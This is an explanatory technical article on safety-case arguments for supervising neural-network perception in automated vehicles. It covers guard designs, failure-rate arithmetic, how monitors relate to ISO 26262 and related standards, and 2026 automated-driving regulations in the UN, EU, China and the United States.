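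One safety-case template for a monitored sensor has three sub-claims: the sensor, including its neural network, performs as required; guards detect when the system may be leaving the region in which it is safe; and a recovery function then brings it back to that region.

The difficult part is the side claim that these three combine into a safe system. Suppose the guards detect 99% of failures and the recovery function stops the car safely in 99% of its tests. Even if both figures are correct, their product, about 98%, can overstate the share of failures that end safely when engineers tested the stops on dry roads and most failures happen in heavy rain.

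The template has three types of guard:

- An **environment guard** checks whether the network is working in conditions it can handle. A simple one could use a light sensor to detect that it is too dark.
- A **health guard** looks for signs of trouble inside the system, such as unusual neuron activity or a lack of computing power. Heartbeats and timeouts fit best here.
- A **behaviour guard** checks inputs and outputs against fixed limits. It could reject an object list in which a lorry jumps 20 metres between two pictures.

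Bloomfield and colleagues warn that a method suited to one type of guard may not suit another. One method for environment guards trains the network to output a confidence c along with its prediction P. During training, the software replaces the prediction with

cP + (1 − c)T,

where T is the correct answer. If the correct answer is 1 and the network predicts 0.2, a confidence of 0.9 gives 0.28, but a confidence of 0.1 gives 0.92. The network therefore scores better if it admits that it is unsure, and a penalty for low confidence stops it from doing so every time. The resulting c is not a probability, so engineers have to find a suitable alarm threshold by testing.

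One method for health guards slightly changes the parts of the picture that most influence the result, then runs the network again on each altered copy. If 62 of 100 copies give the same class as the original, the confidence is 0.62. A low value means the answer is unstable. The network may still give the same wrong answer for every copy of a strange object, so a high value doesn't mean the scene is familiar.

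Bloomfield and colleagues keep machine learning out of the guards and the recovery function in their example. The safety case has to rely more on these parts than on the network, and conventional software is easier to verify.

The recovery claim covers increasingly severe reactions: briefly correcting the car's course, slowing down, stopping temporarily and abandoning the trip. For the loss of all sensors, the template includes an "eyes closed" strategy, in which the car keeps a safe distance from everywhere other vehicles could have reached. The simplest version is to slow down and stop. By the earlier calculation, the last trusted scene is of little use after about three seconds, so the safety case needs a separate claim that the car always drives slowly enough to stop within that time. If the car braked at a gentle 4 metres per second squared, the limit would be 43 km/h, even with no delay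 before braking.

### Answering the defeaters, or accepting them

A defeater is a reason to doubt a claim. Some are evidence that the claim is false, such as a recording of a hang that the supervisor missed. Others weaken the evidence without contradicting the claim, such as the fact that engineers ran the tests on a faster computer than the car's. Bloomfield and colleagues held workshops to collect defeaters for their templates. Four of these defeaters matter most for a perception supervisor.

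If the network and its guard use the same camera stream, one frozen buffer can make both fail. Engineers can give the guard different data, run it on a different computer, or accept some dependence and include it in the calculation. Using radar and a separate chip largely addresses the risk of frozen buffers, but not the risk from every kind of weather. Engineers may therefore have to accept a restriction in the safety case, such as no driving in dense fog, and add a guard that measures visibility.

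Even a small remaining dependence between the sensors' failures can more than double the share of objects missed. Bloomfield and colleagues calculate that a majority vote of five independent sensors, each with a precision and recall of 0.9, reaches 0.991, which means it misses about 0.9% of objects. If one object in 50 is so unusual that all five sensors miss it, the vote misses at least 2%.

**The guard is too slow.** For example, if the network needs 20 milliseconds per picture, the health guard with 100 altered copies takes two seconds to process them one after another, but the alarm had to come within 0.9 seconds. The best answer is to simplify the guard. The guard can also report that it is falling behind, and the supervisor can treat a missing verdict as an alarm. This matters most when the guard shares a processor with the network, because overheating slows both.

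An overly sensitive guard can make the car less safe, because needless stops expose it to rear-end collisions. An attacker could also stop a car that has no fault by showing it pictures designed to lower the network's confidence. Bloomfield and colleagues recommend weighing missed failures against false alarms for the whole system and simulating the effects early in the design. Any useful guard will raise some false alarms, so the developers have to state in the safety case how many they accept.

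**Retraining has made the guard outdated.** Terrosi and colleagues found that an improved network can make the car as a whole less safe, because the monitor was better at catching the old network's errors. Engineers also need to recalibrate the threshold for the learned confidence after every change to the network. They can't answer this defeater permanently, so the safety case should name the versions of the network and the guard that it covers, and the car should disable self-driving with any other combination. The templates include a separate argument for updates, which has to show that each change is adequate and has been correctly implemented and deployed.

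Behaviour guards are also limited because a tiny change in the picture can greatly change a network's output, and a guard won't detect this if the new output is still within the permitted range.

### Two designs with the same floor

An invented example shows how the sub-claims on detection and independence limit what a design can achieve. A perception module stops once per 1,000 hours, and its supervisor fails to detect 1% of these stops. The rate of undetected stops is

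10⁻³ × 0.01 = 10⁻⁵ per hour.

This is one in 100,000 hours, so a fleet of 1,000 cars that each drive ten hours a day would have one every ten days.

Suppose engineers then add a second perception channel that also fails at a rate of 10⁻³ per hour. If one channel fails, the car continues on the other for at most six minutes, or a tenth of an hour. If the failures are independent, the chance that the other channel fails in that time is 10⁻³ × 0.1 = 10⁻⁴. Either channel can fail first, so the car loses both at a rate of 2 × 10⁻³ × 10⁻⁴ = 2 × 10⁻⁷ per hour.

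Now suppose 1% of the first channel's stops have a cause that also stops the second, such as a short circuit in a shared power supply. These joint failures occur at

0.01 × 10⁻³ = 10⁻⁵ per hour,

which is 50 times the rate for independent failures and the same floor as before. Making the second channel more reliable barely lowers this floor, because the shared event stops it anyway.

| Design | Event | Rate per hour |
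|---|---|---|
| One channel, 1% of stops undetected | The car drives on without noticing | 10⁻⁵ |
| Two independent channels | The car loses both | 2 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Two channels, 1% common-cause failures | The car loses both | About 10⁻⁵ |
| The same, and the supervisor detects 99% of joint losses | The car loses both without noticing | About 10⁻⁷ |
| The same, but one shared event in ten also disables the supervisor | The car loses both without noticing | About 10⁻⁶ |

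Although the two floors are equal in size, an undetected loss of the only channel is more dangerous than a detected loss of both channels, because the car keeps driving when it could have made a blind stop. A second channel and a good supervisor therefore work best together, as long as the same event can't disable both.

The rates also need evidence. By the 3/n rule, 300 injected faults without a miss would support the claim that the supervisor misses less than 1% of faults. Engineers can't test the common-cause share the same way, because they can only inject shared causes they already know about. They would have to observe about 300 natural stops of the first channel without a joint failure, which takes 300,000 hours of driving. Ten test cars driving ten hours a day would need more than eight years, and a fleet of 1,000 cars a month. A developer without a large fleet therefore has to justify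 independence mainly by analysis.

The calculation of collision risk should also include false stops. If one undetected loss in ten leads to a collision, the single channel has 10⁻⁶ collisions per hour. If the car also makes one false stop per 100 hours, and one in 10,000 of those stops causes a collision, false stops add another 10⁻⁶ per hour. A more sensitive setting that halves the undetected losses but triples the false stops would then raise the total from 2 × 10⁻⁶ to 3.5 × 10⁻⁶ collisions per hour.

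### Why hardware targets do not carry over

ISO 26262 sets numerical targets for hardware. At ASIL D, random hardware failures should violate a safety goal less than 10⁻⁸ times per hour, and safety mechanisms should cover at least 99% of the failure rate that could otherwise violate the goal directly. It is misleading to judge the example's floor of 10⁻⁵ by the hourly target, which is 1,000 times lower.

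Hardware fails at random, for example when a neutron flips a bit or a solder joint cracks, and manufacturers can estimate how often this happens across thousands of identical parts. Software doesn't wear out, but a bug can make it fail under particular conditions. If a program crashes whenever more than 200 objects are in view, it may never crash on a country road but crash every afternoon outside a railway station. Its failure rate depends on the route as much as on the program, and may change with the next update.

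Duplication also helps less against bugs than against random hardware faults, as the Ariane 5 failure showed. For software, ISO 26262 therefore prescribes design, review and testing methods that are stricter at higher safety levels, and sets no target failure rate.

Learned behaviour fits the hardware model even less well. A network that misses a pedestrian in low sun may have no broken part and no programming error. Diagnostic coverage is a share of a component's failure rate, so it can't measure this kind of failure, and a supervisor that detects 99% of bit flips may detect few missed pedestrians.

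A safety case can still use numbers for software and neural networks. Bloomfield and colleagues suggest arguing about a guard's reliability if engineers can't prove it correct, and discuss statistical methods that combine test results with earlier evidence. Any such number, including the invented rate of one stop per 1,000 hours, would apply only to one software version and one kind of driving.

### Can a strong monitor make up for a weaker network?

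Developing a neural network to ASIL D is very hard, so many designs assign that level to a simple monitor and a lower one to the network. ISO 26262 allows this through decomposition, which lets engineers split an ASIL D requirement into one at ASIL D for the monitor and one at QM (ordinary quality management) for the function it monitors.

Bloomfield and colleagues similarly aim for an architecture that relies less on parts that are hard to trust. In 2021 they thought it plausible to claim that a tracker identifies 80% of pedestrians who are visible for at least a second. Figures like this are why they wanted other safeguards around the network, though networks have improved since.

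The standard attaches two main conditions. The monitor and its reaction must satisfy the original requirement by themselves, whatever the network does, and the two elements must be sufficiently independent. Whether the monitor can satisfy the requirement depends on what the requirement is:

- **The car brakes if object lists stop arriving.** A timer and a brake controller can do this without any help from the network, so the decomposition works.
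- **The car brakes for a stationary obstacle in its path.** The lidar detector in Perception Simplex can do this in clear weather and below a certain speed. The decomposition works within those limits.
- **The car does not hit a pedestrian who steps off the kerb.** The monitor would have to find the pedestrian and predict the next step. It would then be doing the network's job and need the same evidence, so the decomposition gains little.

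A monitor's integrity level describes how carefully engineers developed it, not how many perception failures it can detect. For example, a timer developed to ASIL D will still not detect wrong object lists.

The network's failure rate still matters. If less careful development makes the module in the example stop working once per 100 hours instead of once per 1,000, the same supervisor misses ten times as many failures, or 10⁻⁴ per hour, and the car makes ten times as many emergency stops.

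A third problem is that stopping can be dangerous. In a motorway tunnel, for example, the car must keep perceiving the road, so a monitor that can only switch perception off is not enough. The strict integrity level must then apply to a fallback channel that can drive the car, as in the hot standby design with a simple ASIL D path beside the normal one.

The claim therefore holds for crashes, hangs and late output if the car can stop safely wherever it drives and its module rarely fails. It does not hold for silent failures in general. Even where the claim holds, ISO 21448 applies to the network, because a lower integrity level for malfunctions doesn't make poor performance acceptable.

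### What the standards require

Five documents cover different parts of the argument:

| Document | What it requires or recommends for failure detection |
|---|---|
| ISO 26262 | Mechanisms that detect malfunctions and bring the system to a safe state within the fault-tolerant time interval, with numerical targets for hardware only |
| ISO 21448 | A search for conditions in which a fault-free system performs too poorly, measures to reduce the risk, and continued observation after launch |
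| ISO/PAS 8800 (2024) | An assurance argument for the AI parts of a vehicle, covering training data, errors in the output, and measures such as monitoring during operation |
| ISO/TS 5083 (2025) | Guidance on the safety of the whole automated driving system at Levels 3 and 4, from design to operation |
| UL 4600 | A complete safety case that addresses listed topics, including faults and machine learning, with indicators that show during operation whether its claims still hold |

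A safety case for a perception supervisor needs ISO 26262 to cover malfunctions and ISO 21448 to cover poor performance. ISO/PAS 8800 adapts both approaches to AI.

ISO/TS 5083 covers the level above. Its predecessor, ISO/TR 4804 (2020), listed recognising and reacting to insufficient performance among the abilities an automated vehicle needs. A draft contents list from ISO puts the definition of acceptable risk before the safety requirements, so developers would set the limit on risk before they know what their design can achieve. According to BSI's *Road vehicles. Safety for automated driving systems. Design, verification and validation*, ISO/TS 5083 exempts systems already in operation or under development when it was published.

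None of the five specifies what share of a network's wrong outputs a monitor has to detect, so the developer has to choose a figure and defend it. UL 4600, an American standard, sets no pass mark for road performance.

### The rules in force and on the way

Regulators have also moved towards safety cases. On 24 June 2026, a United Nations forum adopted the first global rules for automated driving (The Straits Times, *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN*, 2026). The rules are in two parallel texts because countries belong to two different vehicle agreements.

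Global Technical Regulation No. 26 belongs to the 1998 agreement, whose members include the United States and China. Each member decides through its own procedure how much of the regulation to adopt. UN Regulation No. 185 belongs to the 1958 agreement, whose members recognise each other's vehicle approvals. It was not yet in force in early December 2026. The United Nations (2026) notified members of the regulation on 30 July. It is adopted after six months unless more than a fifth of them object, so it could take effect at the end of January 2027.

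The law firm Sidley Austin calls the safety case the "center of gravity" of the draft global regulation on automated driving. Manufacturers must also run an audited safety management system, record driving data and report safety-relevant events after launch, according to its *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). The draft sets no quantitative performance limits. A car must be free from unreasonable risk and drive at least as well as a competent and careful human, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems* (2026).

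*ADS* (2026), a page in GlobalAutoRegs' database of vehicle rules, summarises a June proposal for the final text. The proposal would have manufacturers describe how each feature responds to failures, including by fallback, redundancy, diverse systems or switching the feature off. Much of the detail is still undecided. In autumn 2026 the United Kingdom listed unresolved questions about the stopped condition, which the UN texts call a "mitigated risk condition", including how to assess its risk and what must happen afterwards. It also suggested possible requirements for cars whose expected remote support does not arrive, as may have happened in Wuhan. Japan proposed examining whether end-to-end networks need their own rules. GlobalAutoRegs also lists a guidance document, dated 13 November, that covers failure situations and the structure of safety cases.

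The European Union already approves fully automated vehicles under its 2022 regulation, which requires authorities to assess whether the manufacturer's safety concept covers the relevant scenarios, hazards and risks. Most of these vehicles are limited to 1,500 registrations per type per year. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) lifted that limit in March 2026, but only for automated valet parking at no more than 30 km/h.

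The parking rules require the car to go directly to a minimal risk condition when it sustains "recognised damage", so the requirement does not cover damage the car fails to detect. If a brief positioning error makes the car appear to have left its permitted area, the rules avoid a needless stop by letting it continue once it has confirmed its position.

China has gone furthest towards detailed requirements. Regulators approved its mandatory standard GB 44721—2026 on 30 July 2026, and it is due to take effect on 1 July 2027, according to Inner Mongolia News' *《智能网联汽车 自动驾驶系统安全要求》强制性国家标准正式发布* (2026). The standard covers cars, buses and lorries at Levels 3 and 4 but not automated parking. It requires the system to drive at least as safely as a qualified and attentive driver, and specifies when a car must start its minimal-risk strategy and how to carry it out.

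Inspectors will check the manufacturer's safety organisation and whether its safety file is complete and robust. An independent laboratory then confirms the results in simulation, on a track and on the road. Xinhua's *自动驾驶系统安全要求国家标准发布* (2026) adds that Level 3 cars must monitor whether the driver can take over. According to 凤凰网科技, the June draft also required the car to use its own systems to handle an unstable connection instead of leaving the problem to remote staff.

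The United States has no comparable federal rule for automated driving. Manufacturers certify their own vehicles against general safety standards, and no authority approves the driving system before sale. NHTSA invited comments on the draft UN text in its *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026), but Sidley considers it almost certain that the country will not adopt the text as domestic regulation. A bill introduced in February 2026, the SELF DRIVE Act, would clarify and expand NHTSA's authority.

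In July 2026 NHTSA also began updating its voluntary guidance. According to GlobalAutoRegs, one proposed chapter covers safety cases, and the comment period runs until 31 July 2027. For now, an American developer can launch a driverless car without showing a federal regulator how the car detects a failed perception module, though NHTSA can investigate defects and order a recall afterwards.

### What existing systems can show

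*Safety of Perception Systems for Automated Driving* (Kochanthara, Singh and colleagues, 2024) examines how far a real design meets such requirements. It derives 58 safety requirements for using Apollo's perception software on a Dutch motorway. The design met 38, including all those for conventional software. The 20 unmet requirements all concern machine learning and make up most of the requirements specific to it.

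This matches the pattern in the monitors. Engineers have decades of experience with timeouts, checksums and process restarts, and much less with checking what a network has learned. The 38 requirements are also met only at the design level, meaning the architecture provides for them. A check at that level doesn't show whether the code works or is switched on. Apollo's Guardian, for example, is part of the design but off by default.

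Commercial developers publish parts of their safety arguments. Aurora, which develops driverless lorries, released the framework of its safety case in 2021. One of its five main claims is that the vehicle is acceptably safe when faults and failures occur, and subclaims cover how the vehicle handles them. The public version omits the supporting evidence.

Waymo's *Building a Credible Case for Safety* (Favarò, Fraade-Blanar and colleagues, 2023) divides hazards into architectural, behavioural and in-service operational. A safety case therefore needs separate evidence for a failed computer, which is an architectural hazard, and for misjudging a pedestrian, which is a behavioural one. Waymo's public safety report describes a second computer that runs continuously and brings the car to a safe stop if it detects that the main one has failed. Waymo also states that its cars check their systems for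 faults thousands of times per second.

That rate measures only how often the checks run. To judge the five sub-claims, an outsider would need the share of failures the checks detect, the longest delay before an alarm, the number of false stops, and evidence that the second computer does not fail when the first does. Neither Aurora's framework nor Waymo's safety report gives this information. Under the new UN and Chinese rules, manufacturers will have to show their supporting evidence to the authorities or inspectors, but not necessarily to the public.
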